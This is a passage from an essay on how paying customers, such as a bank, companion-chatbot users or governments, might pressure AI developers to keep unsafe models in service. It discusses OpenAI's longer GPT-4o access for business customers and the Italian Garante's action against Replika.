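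The bank wouldn't need a public hashtag campaign either. If it pays the developer $1 million a month, it brings in as much revenue as 50,000 subscribers paying $20 each, and 50,000 is the lowest estimate of how many people chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026. The bank could make its case in a private meeting, and nobody outside would know that the developer had faced any pressure.

OpenAI let business customers and developers keep GPT-4o for longer than ordinary subscribers, although these customers held no vigils for the model. This mildly suggests that they had more influence, but it doesn't prove it, because companies often need more time to replace software that other work depends on.

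A bank that wanted to keep an unsafe AI would in some ways be easier to refuse than a companion chatbot's users. It wouldn't be attached to a particular model the way Rui was, so it should accept any replacement that does the job as well. It also can't claim that the harm is a private matter, as an adult with a companion chatbot can, and applicants it rejects may be able to sue or complain to a regulator.

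Governments are a harder case because they can be both customer and regulator. The Garante could act against Replika without disrupting any public service. If a police force or an army depended on an AI system, a government that ordered the system withdrawn would lose a tool it relied on.
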